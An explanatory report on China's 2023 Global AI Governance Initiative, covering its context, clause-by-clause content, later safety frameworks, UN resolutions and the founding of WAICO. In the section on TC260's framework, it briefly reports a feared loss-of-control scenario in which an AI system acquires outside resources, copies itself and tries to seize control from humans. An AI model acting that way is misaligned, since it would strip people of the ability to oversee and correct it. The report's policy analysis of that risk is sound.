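# China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023

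## What China announced in October 2023 and why then

The Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative) is a short, non-binding statement of how the Chinese government wants countries to govern artificial intelligence together. Xi Jinping, China's president, announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum. Later Chinese proposals build on it, including one for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body in Shanghai whose founding agreement dates from July 2026.

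The forum is part of the Belt and Road Initiative, the programme of overseas infrastructure and investment that Xi launched in 2013. China had hosted partner governments at two earlier forums, in 2017 and 2019, and the third marked the programme's tenth anniversary. More than 10,000 registered representatives from 151 countries and 41 international organizations attended, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 19, 2023* (2023).

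AI was a small part of Xi's speech. In *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development*, Xi (2023) listed eight steps for Belt and Road cooperation. The fifth, on science and technology, included a pledge to bring the number of joint laboratories with other countries to 100 within five years, followed by two sentences on AI. Xi said that China would put forward an initiative on AI governance at the forum and was ready for more exchanges and dialogue on the subject. He did not describe the initiative's contents or attach any money to it, although the speech promised 350 billion yuan of new Belt and Road financing from each of two state banks.

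Two government bodies released the contents. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published the text on the day of the speech, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. The text appeared in both Chinese and English, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. The foreign ministry released a spokesperson's summary that afternoon, and the English text on its website is dated 20 October.

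### What kind of document it is

The full text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is roughly a thousand words long. It has three opening paragraphs on the promise and risks of AI, followed by eleven one-paragraph suggestions, introduced with "we would like to suggest the following". Most of the list is phrased as "we should", "we oppose" or "we call for".

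The Initiative is not legally binding on China or any other state. It gives other governments nothing to sign, sets no deadline, and creates no body to check compliance. It is also not a Chinese law. AI companies in China answer to domestic rules, such as the interim measures on generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration released in July 2023.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), called the Initiative part of China's effort to advance the Global Development Initiative, the Global Security Initiative and the Global Civilization Initiative. Xi launched these broad foreign-policy programmes between 2021 and 2023, and they cover economic development, security between states, and exchange between cultures. The ministry also tied the AI initiative to the "community with a shared future for mankind",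 Xi's general phrase for the international order China would like to see.

The security programme already had some AI content, including in a concept paper Beijing released in February 2023. According to the United Nations record of a Security Council meeting that July, China's ambassador Zhang Jun said that in this paper China had offered to promote an international mechanism on AI open to all countries, with a governance framework and standards based on broad consensus. China makes much the same offer in the opening paragraphs of the Initiative.

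### The letter to the United Nations

Five days after the speech, China sent the text to the UN Secretary-General "for your reference" and asked the UN to circulate it as a General Assembly document (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). The UN did so on 30 October under the symbol A/78/565. The document is three pages long, including a one-page covering letter.

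Member states often have letters circulated under a symbol like that one. Circulation sends a text to every other member and gives it a permanent reference, but it involves no debate or vote, so the symbol does not indicate UN approval. A government that raises no objection has not thereby agreed to anything. General Assembly resolutions, which members do adopt, have symbols that begin with A/RES.

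Zhang asked for the text to be circulated under five items of the Assembly's agenda: information technology for sustainable development, science and technology for development, information security, the convention that bans biological weapons, and cybercrime. None is specifically about AI, but the choice of items suggests that China wanted the text on file for debates about both security and development.

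### The American chip controls

On 17 October, the day before Xi spoke, the United States tightened its limits on sales of advanced computer chips to China. Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips at once, so a country that cannot buy such chips, or the machines that make them, will find it harder to build leading AI systems.

The US Commerce Department had announced the limits a year earlier, on 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Companies now needed a US government licence to send China the most powerful chips, goods for its supercomputers, or equipment for its advanced chip factories. If a Chinese company owned the factory, officials would refuse the licence by default. Americans also needed a licence to help advanced chip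 factories in China with their work. The department gave mainly military reasons. It said China used these chips to develop weapons and speed up military decisions, and also to commit human rights abuses.

The 2023 update dealt largely with ways around those rules. Under the 2022 version, a chip fell under control only if it was both very powerful and very fast at passing data to other chips. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had responded by selling China versions with a slower data link, the A800 and H800. International Business Times named both as chips that the new rules would restrict. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) lists the main changes:

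- The department dropped the data-link test. A chip now needs a licence if it exceeds either the old performance limit or a new limit on "performance density", which is roughly computing power for a given area of chip.
- Sellers of certain chips just below the limit must notify the US government, which then has 25 days to decide whether the sale needs a licence.
- The licence requirement follows the buyer's ownership. A subsidiary abroad needs one too if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, in Macau or in another country under a US arms embargo.
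- More types of chipmaking equipment came under control, and the department put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on its trade blacklist.

Chips for consumer products got an exemption.

### The British summit

Two weeks after the forum, on 1 and 2 November, Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The summit dealt mainly with the serious harm that "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, might do through misuse or loss of control.

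According to Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, former prime minister Liz Truss criticised her successor, Rishi Sunak, for inviting China to the summit. Sunak replied that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared the stage at the opening session with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had issued the new chip rules fifteen days earlier.

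China then joined the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the summit's joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI and to develop risk-based policies in their own countries. Like the Initiative, the declaration is a political statement with no means of enforcement.

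### Was the Initiative an answer to either?

Much of the early coverage presented these events together. Digital Watch's *China launches global AI governance initiative* is typical. It notes that the announcement came a day after the latest American chip restrictions and shortly before the British summit, and it places all three in the context of the technological rivalry between China and the United States. This framing makes it easy to read the Initiative as a reply.

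In one of the eleven suggestions, China opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, and the US chip controls seem the most obvious target. But the 17 October update to those controls probably did not prompt the text.

Boak (2023) reported the update in *Biden's chip war against China is ramping up with new restrictions* at 9:30 a.m. US Eastern time, which was 9:30 p.m. in Beijing. Xi spoke the next morning, and the foreign ministry posted its summary of the Initiative at 1:52 that afternoon, about sixteen hours after the news report. Officials are very unlikely to have conceived, cleared and translated an eleven-point position and fitted it into a presidential speech in that time.

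This rules out only the simplest version of the claim. Washington had already told Beijing that new rules might come as soon as early October, according to *US warned China to expect updated export curbs this month* (Freifeld and Alper, 2023), so Chinese drafters could have written with the update in mind before it appeared.

The Initiative's text, however, closely follows what China had been saying for months. Jeong's *China Says US Semiconductor Export Controls Are "Self-Blockade and Self-Harm"* reports that the foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and turning science and trade into weapons the day after the first controls, in October 2022. At the Security Council meeting of July 2023, Zhang called for "ethics first", a people-centred approach, a stronger voice for developing countries and a central role for the UN. He also attacked "exclusive small clubs"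 and artificial technological barriers. All of these ideas are in the Initiative, some in nearly the same words.

The Initiative's wording is even closer to a speech from August, eight weeks before the forum. Xi (2023), in *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, told a summit of the BRICS countries (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) that they should develop AI governance frameworks and standards with broad consensus, to make the technology "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable". The Initiative repeats that phrase word for word. So by the time of the forum, the grievance over chips was a year old, and much of the Initiative's language dated from August or earlier.

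China responded directly to the update on 18 October, when its Commerce Ministry called the new controls "improper" and urged Washington to lift them (Fortune, 2023). The Initiative, by contrast, does not mention the United States or chips.

The link to Bletchley looks stronger, at least in terms of preparation. In June, Britain had announced plans for an autumn summit, and it repeated them at the July Security Council meeting where Zhang spoke, so Beijing had months to decide what to bring. The Chinese delegation promoted the Initiative at the summit, according to *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Wu's speech drew on it heavily. He said that countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI" whatever their size, in the official translation that Reuters quoted, and that line comes almost straight from the Initiative. So does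 a passage in RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), where Wu spoke of developing AI for good while "respecting the rights and interests of humanity". Bill Drexel, an analyst at a Washington think tank, told Henshall that Wu's remark about rights alluded to the chip restrictions. That seems plausible, but the position was already Chinese policy before the summit opened.

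China seems to have wanted to take part in the British process and press its own views there, rather than undermine it. Its signature at Bletchley would be odd if it had meant the Initiative as a rival. The declaration leaves out China's recent complaints about supply chains and technological barriers and its call for a new UN institution on AI. It does include some points that China could welcome, such as help for developing countries and respect for different national approaches. China accepted that text and the plan for further summits, though a government can join one forum while it builds up another.

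The Initiative also had uses beyond foreign summits. In the week of the Bletchley summit, Gao Lin, a director at the Cyberspace Administration, told a Chinese standards meeting that the Initiative should serve as a guiding framework for developing standards, SESEC reported. Gao also proposed researching it and promoting it at major events.

The timing is weaker evidence of China's motives than it first appears, because almost any date in autumn 2023 would have fallen close to someone else's announcement. In the week before the forum, the United States and Singapore announced that they had aligned their AI governance frameworks. The UN Secretary-General was forming an advisory body on AI, the European Union was in the last stage of negotiating its AI Act, and the G7 group of rich democracies published a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October. China also had an obvious reason to choose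 the forum, because it was the host and the audience came largely from the developing countries whose voice in AI governance it said it wanted to raise.

The dates support the claim that Beijing knew the chip update and the summit were coming and put its standing complaint about the controls into a text that its delegates then took to Bletchley. The dates cannot show that the Initiative would have been different, or later, without either event. Dated drafts might show whether officials added or strengthened a clause because of the October update.

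## What the text asks for, clause by clause

In the opening paragraphs of the Initiative, China asks countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security", and invites governments, companies, research institutes and individuals to work out common rules. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the pairing of development with security to a 2014 declaration by Xi that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. In Webster's reading, Chinese officials know that the two can conflict but insist on both. That helps explain why some of the eleven suggestions do not fit together well.

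### Purpose and ethics

Five of the suggestions concern what AI is for and how developers should treat people. AI should be "people-centered", meaning that it should raise human wellbeing and help with problems such as climate change and biodiversity loss. Countries should put "ethics first", with ethical guidelines, ethics reviews of research and clear rules about who is responsible for what. Developers should avoid bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender at every stage, from collecting data to applying the product. Countries should gradually write laws to protect privacy and data. They should also develop "AI for good", which here means following international law and keeping the technology away from terrorists and organised criminals.

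Most governments could accept all this without changing much, and some of the wording is looser than it looks. China opposes "illegal collection" of personal information, so the clause doesn't seem to cover collection that a country's own law permits, including by its police. The text uses the phrase "rights and interests of humanity" but never "human rights", which appears in the Bletchley Declaration. It also makes "ensuring social security" a condition of AI development. The Chinese phrase means the security of society, which is closer to public order than to welfare benefits.

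### Sovereignty and equal rights

Under the initiative, anyone who supplies AI products abroad should respect the host country's sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. This applies to a Chinese chatbot in Europe as much as to an American one in China. The host government is free to set the terms, including what a chatbot may say.

China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' internal affairs and "social systems". Since the paragraph begins with other countries' sovereignty, it is probably mainly about foreign interference. It is unclear whether it also covers a government that shapes opinion at home. It is also unclear how it applies to Chinese models used abroad, because, as Webster notes, developers release them with some political discipline already built in.

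The Initiative calls for all countries, whatever their "size, strength, or social system", to have equal rights to develop and use AI. In context, this is mainly a right not to be obstructed. It does not oblige anyone to supply poorer countries with chips or models, although China separately calls for sharing AI knowledge and helping developing countries.

### The clause against technology blockades

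Without naming anyone, China next opposes "ideological lines" and "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and barriers that disrupt the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures".

A later Chinese document comes close to confirming that the coercive measures are the American chip controls. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), published by China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists supply-chain disruption as a safety risk. It gives "technology barriers and export restrictions" as examples of unilateral coercive measures and puts chips first among the goods at risk, but it attributes the measures only to "certain countries". The word "unilateral" excludes sanctions adopted by the UN Security Council, where China has a veto.

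"Exclusive groups" could describe almost any coalition that coordinates technology policy without China. A recent example is the US-led group Pax Silica. In November 2026 the United States and nine other participants signed a declaration on closer coordination over sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, dismissed it as a political pact. The 2023 text predates that declaration, but its wording would cover it. "Technological monopolies" is less clear, since it could refer to dominant companies as well as to states.

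### Open-source terms and Chinese practice

In the same paragraph, China calls for "global collaboration" to make AI technologies available to the public "under open-source terms". The appeal is addressed to everyone and does not commit any Chinese company to publish anything.

Chinese practice has nevertheless been fairly close to it. Chinese developers have mostly released "open weights", the numbers that a model learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights, run the model and modify it. Open source in the strict sense also requires things like the training code and information about the data. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with an open-weight reasoning model in January 2025. By August 2026, the releases included DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 from Z.ai and Kimi K3 from Moonshot. The state-media article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen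 and Gu, 2026) put Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open model by that measure, and presented it as part of the foundation of China's governance effort. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

The Initiative probably had little to do with the open releases. Webster points out that the official slogan "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 development plan. The companies also have their own reasons, since open release brings them users, investors and staff, and a company short of chips struggles to serve every user itself. Beijing mainly contributed by letting the releases happen, and Webster infers that officials did not regard them as an unacceptable risk.

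In July 2026 there were signs that this might change. Officials had discussed limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Then, on 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, a joint announcement with the science ministry, proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for Xinhua, set out the ministry's explanation of how the rules would treat different cases:

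- Companies could not export AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code.
- They would need a licence to export certain other technologies, such as AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities. Installing a model on servers abroad would count as an export if it contains restricted technology.
- Open-source releases would get a nearly automatic licence, and so would exports to data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad.
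- Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would fall outside the rules. So would foreign customers' use of a model through an app, a website or an API (a connection through which other software can call the model).

The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued the final list yet. In the meantime, companies must register planned transfers of the listed technologies. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster, cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow, but is not doing so.

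The draft may contradict the clause against blockades. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry defended it partly by saying that all major economies control exports to some degree and that China was following international practice. That argument is awkward for a government that lists export restrictions among coercive measures. China can answer that its rules are narrow and aim at no particular country, while the American chip rules single out China. That difference is real, but Washington also cites national security and misuse, so the two governments' reasons are more alike than the Initiative would suggest.

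The two positions had appeared together since 2024. TC260 complains of export restrictions in the same framework in which it tells developers to comply with export-control requirements when they provide models abroad. China therefore seems to object to controls that hold back a particular country, above all itself, rather than to export controls in general. Even on that reading, the ministry's promise of easier terms for some technology exports among members of WAICO, the new Shanghai organization, is hard to reconcile with the Initiative's call for "equal rules for all countries".

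### Testing by risk level

The main safety clause calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", together with "tiered and category-based management". A regulator would first rate a system by how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is. The regulator would use the rating to set how much testing the system needs and what the developer must do later, such as keeping logs or reporting accidents. A spelling checker might need only ordinary quality checks. If a model might help write malicious software, testers would try to make it do so before release, and the developer would have to fix whatever problems they found. The regulator would rate the system again after a major change, the kind of quick adjustment that the Initiative calls "agile governance".

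The Initiative does not define risk tiers or thresholds, and it lists no tests. It does not specify whether the developer, a government laboratory or an independent body should do the testing, and it sets no penalty for failure. Two countries could therefore both follow the clause and treat the same model in opposite ways.

Under the Initiative, developers should also make AI more explainable (so that people can understand why it produced a result) and more predictable, improve the accuracy of their data, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". People should be able to review, monitor and trace the technology. The Initiative separately encourages using AI to prevent AI risks.

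### How China filled in the clause at home

In November 2023, a month after the Initiative was issued, Gao Lin proposed at a TC260 meeting that it should guide Chinese standards, SESEC reported. On 9 September 2024, TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it said was meant to implement the Initiative.

Version 1.0 made the dangers much more concrete. For example, it said that losing human control might involve an AI system that acquires outside resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. It added less about how to grade them. The committee repeated the Initiative's wording about risk levels almost exactly, and called for registration of systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity without giving a number. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) makes the same point by comparing the Chinese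 framework, which sorted risks only by kind, with the EU AI Act, which has four risk levels with rules for each.

Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025. The national computer emergency response centre developed it with research institutes and companies, according to Jiang (2025), in *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors, and the document shows concern about abuse of open-source models and about loss of control, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The new version has three categories of risk. Suppose that a group of hospitals uses an AI assistant to read patients' descriptions of their symptoms and suggest whom a doctor should see first:

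| Risk category | What it covers | Possible problem with the hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in the model, its data or the computing system | It invents a symptom, or underrates pain in groups that its training data barely covers |
| Application | Harm that arises when people use the system | A bad ranking delays urgent treatment, or staff leak patient records |
| Derivative (new in 2.0) | Wider effects on society and the environment | Hospitals cut nursing jobs, or computing strains the power supply |

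The second step is to grade the system. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists three factors: where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The five levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Medical use raises the hospital assistant's grade, but the grade should be lower if the assistant only makes suggestions that a nurse checks. Use in one clinic is also less worrying than use across a country. "Considerable" seems reasonable for a few hospitals and "major" for a national network that acts without a nurse, but another assessor could disagree. When SESEC described the framework, TC260 was still inviting experts to help draft the standard for classifying and grading AI applications.

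The next step after grading is to take precautions. Version 1.0 of the framework already recommended limiting such a system to its intended purpose and, in areas that affect people's health, having emergency controls ready. These are guidelines, though, and Chinese AI rules do not get their force from the framework. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a separate national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, is more specific. It has been in effect since 1 November 2025. According to a note accompanying Georgetown University's English translation, however, it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

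### Military AI

China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. It does not propose to ban any weapon or to require a human decision before an attack. In the safety clause, China calls on "R&D entities" to keep AI under human control, but does not mention armed forces.

China has been similarly cautious about commitments at the international summits on responsible military AI. In The Hague in February 2023, eight months before the Initiative, it joined about 60 countries in endorsing a call to action. It did not endorse the more detailed "blueprint for action" at the Seoul summit in September 2024, or join the declaration at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, which the United States also declined to join. None of these documents was binding, and China's decisions on them do not show how its forces actually use AI.

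Beijing and Washington have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The nuclear agreement is much more specific than anything on military AI in the Initiative.

### Consensus and the United Nations

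China wants international decisions to involve wide participation, a gradual approach and "consensus-based decision-making". It wants companies and other groups to take part, "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". It also wants developing countries to have more representation and a stronger voice, and to get help closing the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it. Consensus protects small states from being outvoted but lets any large state block a rule it dislikes.

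In the last sentence of the Initiative, as published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China backs talks at the UN about setting up an international body to "govern" AI. It does not propose a particular body, though people often summarise the sentence as a proposal for a UN agency for AI. The text leaves open who would belong, what powers the body would have, who would pay for it and when it might start. Although "govern" sounds ambitious, the only work the sentence goes on to describe is coordinating efforts on major issues. A government could support such discussions for years without accepting any authority over its own AI companies.

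### Clauses that pull against each other

Open release is hard to combine with human control and traceability. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, see how people use them or stop someone from removing the safeguards. The best way to reconcile the clauses is to test models first and base release on their risk level. Developers would publish models in the lower tiers and hold back the most dangerous ones, while tracing would apply to companies that run public services on open models. Openness also helps with review, since outsiders can examine the weights. China's draft export controls partly follow this approach. They would make licences easy to get for open releases and ban the export of a few dangerous technologies. But the scheme depends on tests that can identify dangerous models before release, and on a boundary between the tiers, which the Initiative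 does not define.

Equal rights to develop AI are hard to uphold if some systems are too dangerous to spread, since a country that is refused those systems can call the refusal obstruction. Common thresholds would help, because a rule that stops everyone from sharing a certain capability treats countries more equally than a rule aimed at one of them. Such a rule would still favour whoever already has the capability.

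China also wants AI to reflect humanity's "common values", including democracy and freedom, while countries fully respect each other's differences in policy and practice. If these values were a fixed standard, outsiders could use them to criticise how a government uses AI on its own citizens, which the sovereignty clause discourages. The values and the sovereignty clause fit together best if the values are broad aims that each state interprets for itself at home, and states share limits on what they do to one another. This reading is coherent and probably close to what Beijing means. But it gives critics little basis for invoking "freedom" in a dispute over censorship or surveillance, because the government they are criticising decides what the word requires.

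## From the 2023 text to the World AI Cooperation Organization

After the Initiative, China had two proposals to follow up: help for developing countries and talks about an international institution. It began with help for developing countries, which hardly any government opposes.

### 2024: capacity-building at the UN

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese proposal on helping countries build AI capacity. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) shows that it passed without a vote. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). The resolution is not binding, but UN members adopted it, whereas they had only received the Initiative as an attachment to a letter.

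The resolution keeps the Initiative's clause on closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries, so Li (2024) is partly right to say, in *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation*, an article for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, that it embodies the Initiative's core principles. But the resolution's opening lines cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the Initiative never mentions human rights. The resolution also omits the Initiative's criticism of "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures". Both changes probably made it easier for Western governments to accept.

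Three days later, WAIC, the yearly AI conference in Shanghai, issued the Shanghai Declaration. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xi bids for global leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) lists the declaration's five headings as development, safety, governance, public participation and literacy, and quality of life. The declaration mostly restates the Initiative's clauses on purpose and safety, and adds public literacy. It also calls for a global governance mechanism, with the UN as the main channel, but assigns no one to create it.

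China made more specific promises that September, when China and Zambia co-hosted a high-level meeting on AI capacity-building in New York. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, under which China would run ten training and seminar programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. The Initiative had called on everyone to help such countries but had not committed China to anything specific.

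In December, China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. At the UN, a "group of friends" is an informal circle of states with a shared interest and no power to make decisions for other states. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Basu (2026) writes that the group comprises eighty countries and UN entities and holds events and seminars. Taking part in these is weak evidence of support for China's wider views because, as Basu points out, developing countries have joined seminars and used Chinese AI products selectively, without endorsing the rest of Beijing's programme.

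### The Action Plan of July 2025

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization at the opening of WAIC on 26 July 2025, as reported in China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The conference published the Action Plan the same day. The American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) describes the plan as building on the Initiative and notes that it appeared a few days after the White House's AI plan.

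The full text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), has thirteen points:

1. **Opportunities:** governments, companies and others should work together to spread the use of AI.
2. **Innovation:** countries should cooperate on research and reduce technical barriers.
3. **Industry:** AI should be put to work in manufacturing, farming, health care, education and other fields.
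4. **Infrastructure:** countries should build clean power, networks, computing capacity and data centres.
5. **Open ecosystem:** developers should share more resources, especially through open source.
6. **Data:** countries should let data flow lawfully across borders and build good datasets together.
7. **Environment:** they should set energy and water efficiency standards for AI.
8. **Standards:** national bodies should work through the existing international standards organizations.
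9. **Public services:** governments should be early users of AI and regularly assess its safety.
10. **Safety:** countries should assess risks, and test and manage systems accordingly.
11. **UN commitments:** they should carry out the Global Digital Compact, a set of UN commitments on digital technology from September 2024.
12. **Capacity-building:** leading AI countries should help others with infrastructure, laboratories and training.
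13. **Participation:** companies, researchers and other groups should have a part in governance.

Despite its name, the Action Plan contains few actions that anyone could check. It sets no deadlines and assigns no money. It is more practical than the Initiative mainly because it names things to build. The difference is easiest to see on four matters:

| Matter | Initiative (2023) | Action Plan (2025) |
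|---|---|---|
| Computing and data | No clause on building computing infrastructure; data matters mainly for privacy, accuracy and bias | Data centres and computing capacity, common computing standards, shared datasets, and support for the Global South |
| Safety testing | Testing by risk level and tiered management | The same approach, plus sharing information about threats, emergency response, and platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments |
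| Open source | A general call to share AI under open-source terms | International open-source communities and platforms, with safety guidelines; open flow of non-sensitive technical resources |
| The UN | Support for UN discussions on an institution to govern AI | The UN as "main channel", and support for a scientific panel and a global dialogue |

Mutual recognition of assessments could be the plan's most useful addition on safety. If Kenya accepted the results of a test in Shanghai, a developer would not need to repeat the test in Nairobi. But Kenya would first need reason to trust the test, and neither the plan nor the Initiative specifies common tests or thresholds.

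On open source, the word "non-sensitive" allows a government to withhold technology it considers dangerous, as China proposed to do in its draft export controls of October 2026. The Initiative contains no such limit.

The plan also drops some of the Initiative's more contentious material. It has no clause on military AI and no complaint about exclusive groups or coercive measures, though it keeps the mild line about technical barriers. The plan calls the UN the main channel and does not mention a new institution. Li Qiang proposed one separately, in a speech on the day China published the plan.

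### What the UN set up

A month later, on 26 August, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which established two UN bodies on AI. Members had agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact. China did not originate the idea but backed it in point 11 of the Action Plan.

The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, a late draft from July 2025, describes two bodies, and the Assembly largely kept their design. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve in their personal capacity and write a yearly summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Their reports are to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel cannot tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments and others discuss the panel's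 report and exchange experience.

China got much of what it had asked for. Every UN member can take part in the Dialogue, and the draft agenda includes capacity gaps in developing countries and open-source models. But the agenda also includes human rights, and both bodies are limited to non-military AI. More importantly, neither body governs AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that these UN efforts cannot produce binding rules and that no one involved is discussing a treaty.

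When Li Qiang proposed a separate organization, the draft was already in circulation, and Chinese diplomats could see that the UN was heading for a panel that writes reports and a forum for discussion. The timing fits two explanations. Beijing may have wanted a body with staff and projects, which the UN talks were not going to produce, or it may have wanted an organization in Shanghai whatever the UN did.

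### From proposal to 38 founding members

For most of the next year, WAICO existed mainly on paper. In June 2026, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) wrote in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* that it had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but none of the mechanisms it needed to act. They also saw it as the way to turn the Initiative into an organization.

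In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

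SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists these 37 states by region, with 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, India or any member of the European Union.

Some of this membership was predictable. In September 2025 the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group in which China and Russia are the leading powers, issued a declaration on AI. According to GMT8 Press (2025), the declaration welcomed the 2024 UN resolution, China's capacity-building plan and the Group of Friends. The English text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* names nine countries, all of which had signed the WAICO agreement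 by the end of July 2026. India also belongs to the group, but it is not named in the declaration or the WAICO agreement.

By 9 November, China's foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members, according to Xinhua, which did not name the latest one.

A founding member in this sense has signed the agreement but is not necessarily bound by it. By signing, a government approves the text and shows that it intends to join. It accepts the obligations only when it ratifies the agreement, usually after its parliament or a similar body consents. The WAICO agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it.

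The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, decided on 6 November to ratify the agreement. China was the first member to do so, and two more ratifications were still needed. WAICO therefore had 38 founding members but did not yet legally exist. On 9 November, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China was working to get it up and running.

### WAICO's rules

The text of the agreement is public, and Magliveras goes through its main articles. The organization's two main organs will be a Council, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. All member states meet in the Council's plenary sessions and elect a chairperson, with attention to geographical balance. The Council can set up working groups and admit observers.

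At least two-thirds of WAICO's members must be present at a meeting. They try to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 founding members ratified, a meeting would need 26 of them. If exactly 26 attended and all voted, 18 votes would be enough. If WAICO started with the minimum of three members, two could meet and make decisions if they agreed.

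Deciding by a two-thirds majority departs from the Initiative, in which China asked for "consensus-based decision-making". China has no formal veto, so it could lose a vote in the organization it founded. That may not happen often, since China is the host and will probably supply much of the training and technology that attracts other members.

WAICO's members will pay yearly contributions based on their contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has ten classes and a further one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO can accept money from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organization's purposes. It can also earn revenue from cooperative projects. An AI company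 could therefore help fund a body that coordinates AI rules, and the Council would judge whether that was a problem.

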